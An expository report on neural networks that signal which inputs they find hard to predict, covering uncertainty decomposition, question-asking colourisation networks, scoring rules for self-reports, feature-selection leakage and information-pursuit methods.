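# Neural networks that report which inputs they find hard to predict

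## What a report of difficulty is

A neural network can produce, along with its answer, an estimate of how likely that answer is to be wrong. This report of difficulty may be a probability, a request for help, a highlighted patch of an image or a sentence expressing doubt. For example, a network that adds colour to old photographs can see the shape of a parked car in the grey tones, but it can't see whether the car was red or blue, because a red car and a blue car of the same brightness produce the same grey. The network still has to choose a colour, so an accurate report would mark the bodywork as a guess and leave the sky unmarked.

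Reissmann and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Multimodal Image Colorization*, retrained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, to colour grey pictures. One version received only a grey picture of a vintage car and had to guess the car's colour. Another also received a short text and coloured the same car red, blue, green or yellow, depending on the word in the text.

The colouring network is what machine learning calls a predictor, a function that takes an input (the grey picture) and returns an answer (a colour for every pixel). Millions of adjustable numbers inside the network determine which answer it returns for each input. The loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. A common choice is squared loss, the square of the difference between the predicted value and the true one. During training, a program runs the network on many inputs with known answers, computes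 the loss, and shifts the adjustable numbers to lower it. Colouring suits this procedure well because any colour photograph can supply a training example, with a grey copy as the input and the original colours as the answer.

A large network can memorise its training examples, so low loss on them is little evidence that it can predict new ones. Researchers therefore measure the loss on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training. In *Colorful Image Colorization*, Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) trained a network on 1.3 million photographs, checked it during training on 10,000 others, and tested it at the end on a separate 10,000. Claims about where a network errs, or how good its reports are, need data like that final test set.

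### Three meanings of "hard to predict"

In the simplest sense, an input is difficult for a network if the network's loss on it is high. For example, if a network colors the sky blue in a photograph taken at sunset, its loss on that picture is large. The loss measures the error in that one answer without identifying the cause.

Ambiguity is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the same input, because several answers fit it, as with the car. Weakness is the error that a better model or more training data could remove without any new information about the input. For example, ladybirds are red in nearly every photograph, so if a network colours them brown because few appeared in its training data, that error is weakness.

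The car's colour can be hard to predict even if the network has no weakness. Let 0 stand for blue and 1 for red, and suppose that half of all cars that look like this one are red and the rest are blue. Under squared loss the best answer is 1/2. It misses by 1/2 whichever colour the car had, so the loss is 1/4, and no amount of training can lower the average. (An answer of 0.9 would give a loss of 0.01 on red cars and 0.81 on blue ones, or 0.41 on average.) Now suppose the same network answers 1/2 for the ladybird, whose true value is 1. The loss is again 1/4, but a better network could remove all of it. A report of "expected loss 1/4" is correct for both pictures, although only the ladybird's loss comes from a gap in the network's training.

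Real networks do give the average answer. Zhang and colleagues explain that squared loss pushes a network towards the mean of the plausible colours, which tends to be greyish. *Multiple Hypothesis Colorization* (2016) describes the same effect in clothing, which comes out greyish, while sky and grass get nearly exact colours.

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, give the split its general form. Write f(x) for the network's answer on input x, and R(f, x) for its expected loss there, averaged over all the true answers that could go with x. Let f\* be the predictor with the lowest possible expected loss at every input, known as the Bayes predictor. Then

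R(f, x) = R(f\*, x) + [R(f, x) − R(f\*, x)]

The first term is ambiguity, which the technical literature calls aleatoric uncertainty. The bracketed term is weakness, which Lahlou and colleagues call excess risk and use as their measure of epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty from lack of knowledge. For squared loss, if the true answers have mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the sum becomes σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))². The two terms are 1/4 and 0 for the car, and 0 and 1/4 for the ladybird. Weakness can arise because the family of functions that the network can represent doesn't include f\*, or because limited data and computing time left training short of the best function in the family.

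The split is hard to measure because nobody can observe R(f\*, x) for real photographs. Reissmann and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon met this problem with a second set of networks, small U-Nets (a standard design for turning one image into another). Several versions without captions stayed at a held-out loss between 0.0135 and 0.0155, even after a fivefold increase in data. With captions the loss fell to 0.0104. They conclude that missing information, rather than lack of capacity, had kept the loss from falling further. That is probably right about cars, and it fits their observation that landscapes with stock colours gained less from text. But it can't explain the whole gap, because a later U-Net without captions reached 0.0120, which means part of the plateau came from the weakness of the earlier networks. Captions also name the objects in a picture, not just their colours, which helps a network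 that had failed to recognise them.

The boundary also depends on which input features and which model family one holds fixed. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, notes that measuring additional features can reduce ambiguity, as the word "red" does for the car. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes one school that counts the error of the best model in a given family as irreducible, and another that calls it reducible because one could pick a better family. This report follows the second school.

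Young (2026) constructs a more awkward case in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Someone tosses a coin once and hides the result. All the training examples come from region 0, where the labels are fresh coin flips unrelated to the hidden one. The test question comes from region 1, where the label equals the hidden coin. A million more examples from region 0 would leave the answer at fifty-fifty, but a single example from region 1 would reveal it. The uncertainty counts as weakness by the definition above, since training data can remove it without changing the input. But advice to collect more data is useless here unless it specifies that the data should come from region 1.

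### From a question to transparency

Kang, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Models by Allowing to Ask*, proposed that a model's questions could make it more transparent. Their illustration is an agent that asks "what is in the box?" and gets the answer "a cat". The agent gains a fact about the box. An observer gains a fact about the agent, namely that it did not know what the box held. They built asking networks, which colour a picture and request the true colour of regions they select, and concluded that asking makes a model "reveal its weaknesses". The reasoning has three steps:

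1. A model asks about, or flags, what it cannot predict. (A flag is a report of difficulty cut down to yes or no by a threshold.)
2. An observer can read the flag.
3. So the observer learns where the model is weak.

The first two steps are empirical premises, and the third does not follow from them. Ambiguous inputs are also hard to predict, and an accurate flag on the grey car reflects the task's ambiguity rather than a weakness in the model. This is a particular problem for the original work because Kang and colleagues chose colouring as a model case of a task with many right answers, where a good asker should spend most of its questions on ambiguity. The conclusion requires either a further premise, that the flagged difficulty is mostly weakness in the model, or some way to subtract the ambiguity.

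Researchers can test the first premise by comparing a network's requests for hints with its measured errors, by penalizing the network for each hint, or by checking a language model's stated uncertainty against its mistakes. They can test the second premise by showing people the highlighted regions. They test the conclusion by asking whether a separate estimator can predict a model's loss better than the model's own probabilities do, or whether an outsider could have found the weak points without a report. A rise in accuracy after the network receives hints tests none of these steps, because the true colour of a region improves a picture whatever the reason for the request.

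The gap in the argument is harmless in selective prediction, where a user needs only the expected loss to decide which answers to throw away. But a developer who is deciding whether to gather more photographs of cars also needs to know what causes the loss.

Asking in order to learn leads to different questions. In *Learning by Asking Questions*, Misra, Girshick and colleagues trained a network to answer questions about computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. After a small starter set of examples, the network received only images. For each image, it generated 50 candidate questions, predicted their answers, and sent one question to a program that had a complete description of the scene. The program's reply became a training example. The network chose the question by expected progress. To estimate this, it tracked how much its accuracy on each possible answer had recently risen,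 as a fraction of its current accuracy, and weighted these gains by the probability it gave each answer. One time in ten, it picked a question at random instead.

The resulting questions went from easy to hard, starting with colours, then sizes and shapes, and ending with counting. One of the networks needed 40% fewer examples to match the accuracy it got from the full standard training set. Misra and colleagues also tried selecting the question whose predicted answer was most uncertain, which is close to what the first step of the transparency argument describes, but this did worse than choosing at random.

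That is a reason not to read a learner's questions as a list of its weak points. An observer who did so early in training would have put colour at the top of the list and missed counting, the harder skill. Questions help a learner where it can make progress, which may not be where its errors are largest. This learner also stops asking when training ends, whereas an asking network continues to ask in use, when an observer most wants to know what it cannot do.

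Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, was concerned with a different danger, inputs unlike anything in the training data. He proposed systems that output a decision and an explanation, with an uncertainty for each, plus a "warning light" for inputs that would force the model to extrapolate. One way to build the light is to treat each training input as a point in space, find the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, and alert the user whenever a new input falls outside it. Inputs with very many dimensions need compressing first. Such a light depends only on where the input lies, so it should stay off for the grey car if the training set is full of cars, and it will miss any weakness on familiar kinds of picture. When it comes on, it indicates a lack of relevant training data, which is closer to weakness than a request for the colour of a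 car is. Elton left the study of such methods for deep networks to later work.

### Scoring a report

Suppose a model attaches to each answer a number r, its stated probability that the answer is wrong. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the answers marked 20% are wrong. Multicalibration requires the same match within many subgroups of inputs. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how r orders the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher r than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A perfect ordering gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

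A proper score is a rule for marking each report under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. The squared score is the standard example. Let y be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and charge the report (r − y)². If the true chance of error is p, the expected charge is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not contain r, so the report does not affect it. The first term is zero at r = p and positive everywhere else, so r = p is the best report. When p = 0.3, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.3, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 0. Some plausible rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between r and y, it would average 0.30 for reporting 0 and 0.42 for reporting the true 0.3, so the rule would favor reporting no doubt.

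The formula adds a correctable error to scatter that remains, much like the split between weakness and ambiguity. However, none of the three measures separates weakness from ambiguity. A report that flagged only ambiguous cars, at the right frequencies, could do well on all three. Accuracy about one's own loss guarantees even less. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a predictor that outputs 1/2 on every yes-or-no question. Its squared loss is always exactly 1/4, which matches its self-entropy, the loss it should expect if its own probabilities were true. The match holds even if nine in ten answers are "yes" and the predictor's probabilities are therefore badly calibrated.

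A report can also have good ordering without good calibration, or the reverse. For example, two reports might cover the same ten answers, two of which are wrong. Report A gives the two wrong answers r = 0.02 and the eight right ones r = 0.01. Every error ranks above every correct answer, so the AUROC is 1, but a reader who believed the numbers would expect about one error in a hundred answers, when the actual rate is one in five. Report B gives all ten answers r = 0.2, which is calibrated but useless for ordering, with an AUROC of 0.5. B has the better squared score, at 0.16 against 0.19. But A is more worth repairing, because held-out data would show the error rate for each of its two values, and those rates could replace the values, while no relabelling can extract an ordering from B. Until it is relabelled, A fails as a source of flags, since a threshold of 0.5 flags none of its answers.

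## How a network learns to ask about parts of its answer

An asking network learns what to ask as a by-product of learning its task, without being told which questions are good. During training, a fixed rule answers the network's questions, and the network learns to ask those whose answers make its final prediction more accurate. Kang and colleagues posted this design online in November 2018. Their paper seems never to have appeared in a journal or at a conference, since the computer-science bibliography DBLP lists it only as a preprint.

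### Predictor, question and reply

The scheme has three functions. The predictor f produces the answer, the question generator g produces a question, and the answer function h replies to it. Training adjusts f and g, while the designer writes h in advance and leaves it alone. Let x be the input, y the true answer, ŷ a predicted answer, q a question and a a reply. At step t,

qₜ = g(x, ŷₜ₋₁, qₜ₋₁)

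aₜ = h(qₜ, y)

ŷₜ = f(x, aₜ₋₁, ŷₜ₋₁, q₁, …, qₜ₋₁)

After T steps, a program computes the loss by comparing the last prediction with y. It doesn't score the earlier predictions or the questions directly. The network has T − 1 chances to ask, because a reply after the last prediction can't change it.

The answer function needs the true answer, which is available during training. After training, a person can take the function's place and reply with any colour they like, so people can also use the same network to steer the result.

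The function h must return only part of the information in y. If it returned all of y, the network could use the same query for every picture, requesting the whole answer and copying it. For colouring, Kang and colleagues therefore limited each reply to a single colour, the average over the queried region.

### Colouring in rounds

A single U-Net serves as both f and g. The version for photographs takes the lightness of each pixel and predicts the two other numbers that determine its colour. The version for cartoons takes only an outline drawing and predicts red, green and blue values. Kang and colleagues trained the photograph version on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and the cartoon version on web comics from the publisher NAVER WEBTOON. They included cartoons because the grey tones in a photograph might already reveal the boundaries between objects.

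Beside its colour channels, the U-Net has one extra output channel, the question map. A sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, gives the map a value at every pixel. Pixels at 1 belong fully to the region whose colour the network requests, and pixels at 0 lie outside it. One round has four steps:

1. The U-Net reads the grey picture together with its previous colouring, its previous question map and the previous reply. In the first round, everything except the grey picture is zero.
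2. It outputs a new colouring and a new question map.
3. The answer function averages the true colours, weighting each pixel by its value in the map. For map values qᵢ and true colours yᵢ, the reply is a = Σ qᵢyᵢ / Σ qᵢ.
4. A program paints the reply back over the region by giving each pixel the value qᵢa. The painted picture goes into the next round.

For example, suppose a strip of four pixels has true values 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, where a bright car meets a dull road. (Each pixel has one number here, for simplicity.) The map (1, 1, 0, 0) covers only the car, so the reply is 0.9. The map (1, 1, 1, 1) covers everything, and the reply is 0.55, which matches neither the car nor the road. The map (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) gives most of the weight to the car, and the reply is (0.81 + 0.81 + 0.02 + 0.02)/2 = 0.83. Multiplying that reply by the map at each pixel gives roughly (0.75, 0.75, 0.08, 0.08).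 The network also receives the map, which helps because 0.08 alone could mean either a dark colour or a low weight.

The map (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) also returns 0.9, because the division in step 3 cancels the map's overall brightness. Only the contrast within a map affects the reply, so an observer can't read a bright map as a sign of greater difficulty.

The averaging rule also makes the questions learnable. If the map's value at pixel i rises slightly, the reply changes at the rate (yᵢ − a)/Σ qⱼ. With the map (1, 1, 1, 1), this rate is (0.9 − 0.55)/4, or about 0.09, for each car pixel, and about −0.09 for each road pixel, so more weight on the car moves the reply towards the car's colour. The training program can trace such a change from the map through the reply and the next colouring to the final loss. It then adjusts the U-Net so that the map produces a more useful reply next time.

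Kang and colleagues departed from the general scheme by giving the network only its latest questions and replies, not the whole history. They expected it to carry earlier replies forward in its intermediate colouring. A network that learned in round one that the car is red would have to paint the car red at once or risk losing the information.

During training, they also varied the number of questions at random from 0 to T, without giving the network the number in advance. T was 4 for photographs and 6 for cartoons. When T = 4, the first question is used in four runs out of five and the fourth in only one, so the network does best by asking its most valuable question first. Kang and colleagues tested the resulting order against measured errors. Random stopping also pushes the network to make every intermediate colouring a real attempt at the picture, because any of them may be the final one,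 which receives the loss. Without random stopping, the network could use an early colouring just to store information for later steps.

The loss is the squared error of the final colouring plus a smoothness term, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values in each question map and multiplies the total by a small weight. On the strip of four pixels, the scattered map (1, 0, 1, 0) has a total difference of 3, while (1, 1, 0, 0) has a total of 1. Kang and colleagues found that without the smoothness term the maps were discontinuous and hard for people to interpret. The maps are therefore readable partly because of a penalty that is unrelated to difficulty.

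The loss doesn't penalise asking, so the network would still produce maps for a picture that it could colour almost perfectly. A question can therefore point to the region of a picture where a hint helps most, but it can't show that the picture as a whole is hard. Kang and colleagues also report that training takes a long time before the network asks different questions at different steps.

### Why the replies need noise

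The first maps also often had low contrast, with middling values spread over several objects, so each reply mixed several colours. The smoothness term may make this slightly worse, because it penalises (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which has a total difference of 0.8, less than the crisp (1, 1, 0, 0), which has a total difference of 1. Kang and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a small amount of random noise to each reply. They attribute the improvement to the noise hiding small differences in colour, which forces the network to concentrate each map on one object.

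A made-up example shows why exact replies could be a problem for an observer too. Suppose a picture has two pixels, each with a true value of 0 or 1. The table gives the exact reply to three maps.

| True pixels | Map (1, 0) | Map (1, 0.1) | Map (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The map (1, 0) reveals the left pixel and nothing about the right one. The map (1, 0.1) looks almost the same, but its four possible replies are all different, so a single number reveals both pixels. An observer looking at the second map would wrongly conclude that the network had queried only the left pixel.

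If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added, the network can still distinguish 0.09 from 0.91 with near certainty, but it will confuse 0 with 0.09 about a third of the time. To recover the right pixel reliably as well, it has to raise the second value in the map. At 0.5 it can recover both pixels more than nine times in ten. The network can therefore still combine requests despite the noise, but the map then plainly shows that it is asking about both pixels.

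This is only an illustration. Kang and colleagues did not try to decode their replies, and decoding would be far harder with real pictures, which have thousands of pixels with many possible colours. The low contrast could also arise because two objects have similar colours. Including both in a map then barely changes the reply, so the network gains little by separating them.

To check whether noise improved the questions, Kang and colleagues used VOC2012, a set of photographs in which people have outlined objects and labelled them by class. They had the network produce four question maps for each photograph and measured what share of each map fell inside the class it overlapped most. This share averaged 75.4% without noise and 86.7% with it.

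The gain is easier to interpret than either number. VOC2012 has 20 object classes, but Kang and colleagues count 22, so they presumably included the background and the label for object borders. In a photograph that is 70% background, a uniform map would score 70%. They don't report this baseline, so it's unclear how much better 75.4% is than the score of a uniform map. The test also doesn't distinguish between objects of the same class, so a map spread over five people in a crowd can score 100%. Nor does it measure difficulty, since a neat map scores the same whether the region it covers is easy or hard.

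### Selections that encode the answer

Researchers have found similar hidden signals in other networks that learn to explain and predict at the same time. In instance-wise feature selection, a selector network processes the whole input and picks a few features, such as pixels, that it rates as important. A predictor network then receives only those features and predicts the answer. Users treat the selection as an explanation of the prediction.

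Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, tested a method of this kind called L2X on pictures of handwritten digits, limiting the selector to one of the 784 pixels. The predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, although no single pixel's value is enough to identify a digit. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded its answer in the position of the chosen pixel, which the predictor had learned to decode. The researchers also proved that the training objective can favour such codes. If the input fully determines the class, there are no more classes than features, and the loss penalises every selected feature, then the best solution for the selector and predictor together selects at most one feature.

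EVAL-X, a separate evaluator network, exposes the code by training on random selections that keep each pixel with probability 1/2. It never sees the selector's choices during training, so it can't learn what they encode. Given L2X's single pixels, it was right 11.4% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. For another method, INVASE, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. Training a fresh network on the selector's own choices would have missed the problem, because that network could learn the code too.

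As a remedy, REAL-X trains the predictor in the same way as the evaluator and lets the selector adapt to it. It reached 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with the evaluator. Two radiologists then ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays, by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best.

An asking network can't pass extra information to its predictor in quite the same way as L2X. L2X's selector receives the whole picture while the predictor receives one pixel, so the choice of pixel can give the predictor new information. The question generator of an asking network receives only what the predictor receives, so its first map can't contain the true colours. The reply can still carry extra information, as with the map (1, 0.1). *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) calls it feature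 leakage when a selection encodes the values of features that it left out. The two-pixel example has a similar effect on the observer, but through the reply. Separate training would not prevent this, because a predictor trained on random maps could still do the arithmetic.

From the second round on, the network has already received a reply when it draws its next map, and it passes that map to the following round. It could therefore use a faint pattern in the map to store an old reply instead of requesting a new one. Kang and colleagues intended the intermediate colouring to serve as the memory, but nothing in their design prevents the network from using the map as memory too.

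The most recent work on feature selection also relies on randomness. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, describe a café whose profit depends on different drinks in warm and cold weather. A selector could blank out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor would learn that a blank means "warm". Temperature would then drop out of the explanation for half the year, though it matters every day. Their method gives each feature a value m between 0 and 1, much like a pixel in a question map, and passes on

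z = m·x + (1 − m)·x̂

where x is the true value and x̂ is a random draw from the values that the feature takes in the data. If x̂ were always 0, a feature with m = 0.1 would arrive at a tenth of its size and the predictor could simply multiply by ten. With a random x̂, it arrives mostly as noise. Ellinson and colleagues can guarantee that nothing leaks only when m is 0 or 1 and the random values fit the features that remain visible. In practice they draw each feature separately, which is easier, and they found no leakage in their experiments.

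### Regions fixed in advance

In *Guiding Users to Where to Give Color Hints*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2022) built another colouring network that requests colours, called GuidingPainter, which they presented at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2023. The paper's stated aim is to colour a sketch with fewer user interactions, and it does not present the requests as a way to understand the model. Jaegul Choo is an author of both colouring papers, though the later one does not cite the earlier.

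GuidingPainter selects all the regions it will request colours for before it receives any colour hints. A segmentation U-Net assigns every pixel of the sketch to exactly one of up to 30 numbered regions. During training, a program fills each of the first few regions with its average true colour. A second U-Net then colours the whole picture from the sketch, the regions and these hints. In use, a person supplies the hints instead.

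Each pixel is assigned entirely to one region, so the training program has no gradual change to use when adjusting the network. Cho and colleagues used a standard workaround, the straight-through Gumbel estimator. It keeps the all-or-nothing assignment when the network colours the picture, but substitutes a smooth approximation when the program calculates how to adjust the network.

The order of the regions comes from random stopping, as in the asking network, but with a different distribution. Before each hint, the simulated user stops with probability 0.125. Region i therefore receives its colour with probability 0.875ⁱ, which is 88% for region 1, 51% for region 5, 26% for region 10 and under 2% for region 30. A picture gets about seven hints on average. Suppose knowing the colour of the sky would lower the loss by 0.5 and knowing the colour of a hat would lower it by 0.1. With the sky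 as region 1 and the hat as region 2, the expected loss falls by 0.51. In the reverse order it falls by 0.47, so training favours putting the sky first. When Cho and colleagues gave every region its hint in every run of a toy task, the ordering disappeared.

Hard edges alone do not prevent hidden signals. A region with ten pixels from one object and one pixel from another returns (10y₁ + y₂)/11, which gives the same four replies as the map (1, 0.1). But GuidingPainter counters this directly with a loss term that penalises variation in the true colours within a region. A smoothness term keeps neighbouring pixels together so that users can interpret the regions. Another term trains the network to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

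The two terms for tidy regions reduce efficiency only a little. Cho and colleagues counted how many hints the model needed to reach a set level of accuracy. Adding both terms raised that number from 11.30 to 11.39 on anime illustrations and from 6.13 to 6.98 on photographs of faces. If a network that asks questions behaves similarly, a designer could make its questions much easier to read without making them much less useful.

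A fixed list of regions conveys less about difficulty than a sequence of questions does. Suppose a sketch shows a coat and a scarf that usually match. A network that asks questions in sequence can learn the colour of the coat, then skip the scarf and ask about something else. GuidingPainter ranks both from the sketch alone, so the scarf's rank stays the same whatever the user says about the coat. The ranking reflects which hints helped most on average in training, so it can't show what remains uncertain after a particular reply.

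Cho and colleagues added a second phase of training so that users can give hints in any order. In this phase, the segmentation network stays fixed and the colouring network receives a random subset of the hints, with each hint included with probability 0.125. This resembles the training of REAL-X's predictor, though the purpose here is users' convenience.

### Questions with fixed meanings

Later models mostly replaced free-form maps with questions whose meaning the designer sets in advance. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) worked with classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "has whiskers" or "has paws", and then use them to predict the class. If an expert corrects a concept, the classifier updates its answer. Their model, IntCEM, also learns which concept to ask the expert about next.

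At each training step, a program reveals the true values of a random set of concepts and randomly chooses how many more the model will ask about. The model picks these one at a time and receives the true value of each. The loss counts errors in the predicted class both before and after these questions. Errors afterwards carry a heavier weight, which grows with the number of questions. Training therefore pushes the model to predict the class more accurately as it receives more true values. An older training method with random corrections penalised errors equally, however many true values the model received.

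IntCEM learns which concepts to ask about from the final loss and by imitating Skyline, a procedure that is given the right class and picks the concept whose true value would most raise the probability of that class. For example, a classifier might give cat and rabbit similar probabilities and be uncertain about both whiskers and ear length. Both animals have whiskers, so Skyline would ask about the ears. The named concepts make the question clear, but it can leave out other concepts the model can't predict, such as whiskers in this example.

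Information pursuit makes the same preference explicit by choosing the question with the highest information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the final answer. If two diseases are equally likely, a test that separates them perfectly gains one bit. The result of a coin toss gains nothing, even though it is unpredictable. In *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one network to choose the questions and another to classify, without needing a full statistical model of the data. Their questions are about the input, such as whether a bird in a photograph has a red wing, and not about parts of the answer.

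*Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025) builds on this method for medical images. According to the paper, both networks see only the questions and answers so far, which also serve as the explanation. This prevents the code that Jethani and colleagues found, because the questioning network has not seen the image, so its choice of question can't give the classifier new information about it.

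Researchers have since applied the same approach to language models. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) uses questions and answers in ordinary sentences, such as a report that a patient feels warm. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), a teacher program keeps explicit probabilities for the possible hidden facts and computes the expected information gain of each permitted question. A language model learns from this teacher on tasks that include decoding a circuit, finding a secret word and recommending a film. The evaluation compares a model's beliefs with exact probabilities, which are a more reliable reference than the model's own account of its beliefs.

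A network can also choose which parts of an image to query without learning a policy for doing so. *Active Diffusion Subsampling* (2024) starts from a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. The method runs several copies, each consistent with the measurements taken so far, and simulates what the next measurement would show in each. It then requests the real measurement at the pixels or scan line where the simulated values vary most. Applied to the grey car, this rule would request the bodywork if some copies came out red and others blue. Each request has an exact meaning, and since nobody trains a questioner alongside the predictor, the two can't develop a private code. But the rule can't detect an error that all the copies share. If the generator had been trained on few ladybirds and coloured them brown in every copy, the method would never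 request the ladybird's colour.

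## Whether the model asks about what is hardest

The argument for transparency assumes that a model asks about what it can't predict. Kang and colleagues tested this on 10,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set. They trained a separate colouring network that never received hints and had it colour each photograph. The distance between its colours and the true ones gave an error value for every pixel. The asking network then drew three question maps for each photograph, and Kang and colleagues compared the error inside each map with the average error over the whole picture.

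The error was highest inside the first map, slightly lower but still above the average inside the second, and well below the average inside the third. Kang and colleagues conclude that the network queries whatever is hardest for it at every step.

The first question supports the premise, since it picked out difficult regions even though nobody told the network to look for them. The third question is more worrying for an observer. The network uses every turn it gets, so it keeps drawing maps when only fairly easy regions remain. Someone who took each map as a sign of difficulty would have marked an easier-than-average part of the picture as hard.

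The formula in the paper can't be exactly what Kang and colleagues computed. It compares Σ Eᵢ, the summed error over all pixels, with Σ qᵢEᵢ, that sum weighted by the question map. No map value exceeds 1, so the weighted sum can never exceed the plain one, and the first question could not have come out above the baseline. Presumably they divided each sum by its total weight, which gives Σ qᵢEᵢ / Σ qᵢ for the map and the mean error per pixel for the picture. For example, if four pixels have errors of 6, 2, 1 and 1, a map that covers only the worst pixel has a weighted sum of 6, below the total of 10, but a weighted average of 6, above the picture's mean of 2.5.

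A larger problem is that the errors come from a different network than the one that asks. If one network colours a region badly and another asks about it, the region is probably hard for any network given only the grey image, as the bodywork of a car is. The error map would not show a weakness peculiar to the asking network. The two networks might share a weakness, for example if neither was trained on enough pictures of ladybirds, but the test can't distinguish that from ambiguity in the image.

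Kang and colleagues could have used the asking network's own errors, since it produces a colouring alongside every question. Those errors would also have reflected the replies. By its third question the network has received two colours, which may have resolved one difficult region but not another, while the error map from the network without hints stays the same throughout.

### What a reply is worth

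Training rewards the model for asking questions that lower the final loss, and the hardest region isn't always the one where a reply lowers the loss most. A short derivation shows how much the two regions can differ.

Let yᵢ be the true colour value at pixel i and a the reply, both uncertain to someone who has seen only the grey picture. Under squared loss the best prediction without a reply is the mean of yᵢ, and its expected error is the variance, Var(yᵢ). Once the reply arrives, the best linear prediction shifts each pixel in proportion to how surprising the reply was:

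ŷᵢ = E[yᵢ] + (Cov(yᵢ, a) / Var(a)) · (a − E[a])

The covariance Cov(yᵢ, a) measures how strongly the pixel and the reply rise and fall together. The expected error at the pixel drops to Var(yᵢ) − Cov(yᵢ, a)² / Var(a), so over the whole picture the reply removes

Σᵢ Cov(yᵢ, a)² / Var(a)

Suppose a picture shows ten specks of confetti, one pixel each, in front of a painted wall that covers a hundred pixels. The specks have independent colours, each with a variance of 9. The wall has a single unknown colour with a variance of 1. The network can query the average colour of either region.

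| | Confetti | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 10 | 100 |
| Variance of each pixel | 9 | 1 |
| Total error before the reply | 90 | 100 |
| Variance of the reply | 0.9 | 1 |
| Covariance of each pixel with the reply | 0.9 | 1 |
| Error that the reply removes | 9 | 100 |

The network should ask about the wall, although each of its pixels is nine times easier than a speck of confetti. It can't rescue the confetti with a cleverer map either. Any set of weights on ten independent pixels of equal variance removes exactly 9, whether the map covers one speck or all of them. (A network that isn't limited to linear prediction can sometimes extract more, as the decoding trick with the map (1, 0.1) showed.)

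This ideal network would fail the question-order test, because its first question would be about a region where the error is 1 per pixel, below the picture's average of 190/110, or about 1.7. So the design doesn't guarantee high error inside the first map, and finding it there tells us something about photographs. In ordinary photographs, the regions that are hard to colour must often be fairly large and uniform, like cars and coats, which makes them useful to ask about.

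The formula also suggests why the maps look like objects. Pixels on one object tend to share a colour, which makes their covariance with the reply large. Noise in the replies also favours concentrated maps. If the noise has a variance of 1, the denominator becomes Var(a) + 1, and a map over all ten specks removes only about 4.3, while a map over a single speck removes 8.1. This fits Kang and colleagues' observation that noise made the network concentrate its maps.

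Statisticians who choose where to take measurements have long distinguished these two aims. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection* (2026) describes two rules for placing sensors one after another. MacKay's rule puts the next sensor where the prediction has the largest variance, and Cohn's puts it where the reading will leave the smallest average variance. In the example, MacKay's rule selects the confetti and Cohn's selects the wall.

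*Active Learning with Statistical Models* applies Cohn's kind of rule by drawing a number of reference points, estimating how uncertain the learner would be at each of them after a given query, and picking the query with the lowest average uncertainty. *Bayesian Transfer Operators in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) computes the same kind of quantity from a candidate's covariance with each reference point and its own variance plus noise, as in the formula above. The choice matters most when answers take a long time to get. Gramacy and Lee (2008), in *Adaptive design and analysis of supercomputer experiments*, drew on both MacKay and Cohn to select simulations of a NASA rocket booster, each of which took 5 to 20 hours on a high-end workstation.

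The derivation assumes a predictor that already knows the right means and covariances, so all of its error comes from ambiguity. A reply can also correct a weakness in the network. If the network colours ladybirds brown, the reply "red" lowers the loss, so training reinforces asking the question. But the same training picture also teaches the network to colour ladybirds red without asking. If the weakness persists, such pictures were probably rare, so the question generator had little chance to learn from them either. A network might still learn that insects in general are easy to get wrong before it learns the colour of each species. On balance, though, a well-trained colouring network should mostly ask about ambiguity.

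### When every colour is equally hard

Cho and colleagues' toy task, Dark Snail, separates difficulty from usefulness, although they built it to check whether their network, GuidingPainter, ranks regions for colour hints sensibly. Squares and rectangles run clockwise across the picture, each half the size of the one before. Each shape is randomly coloured red, green or blue, and the colours change with each batch of training examples. No network can guess the colours from the sketch, so every pixel is equally hard to predict.

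A hint for one shape removes an amount of error proportional to its area. The largest shape accounts for about half the total, so asking about it first is the best policy. GuidingPainter mostly learned this policy. Each of its regions generally stayed within one shape. When the number of hints varied during training, the regions also came in decreasing order of size, except for the fourth.

The mistake at the fourth place is not surprising. Given how often each region receives its colour in training, putting the second-largest shape ahead of the largest would increase the model's error by 0.055 times the error in the largest shape. Swapping the fourth and fifth would increase it by about 0.005 times that error, roughly a twelfth as much, so training does little to correct the swap.

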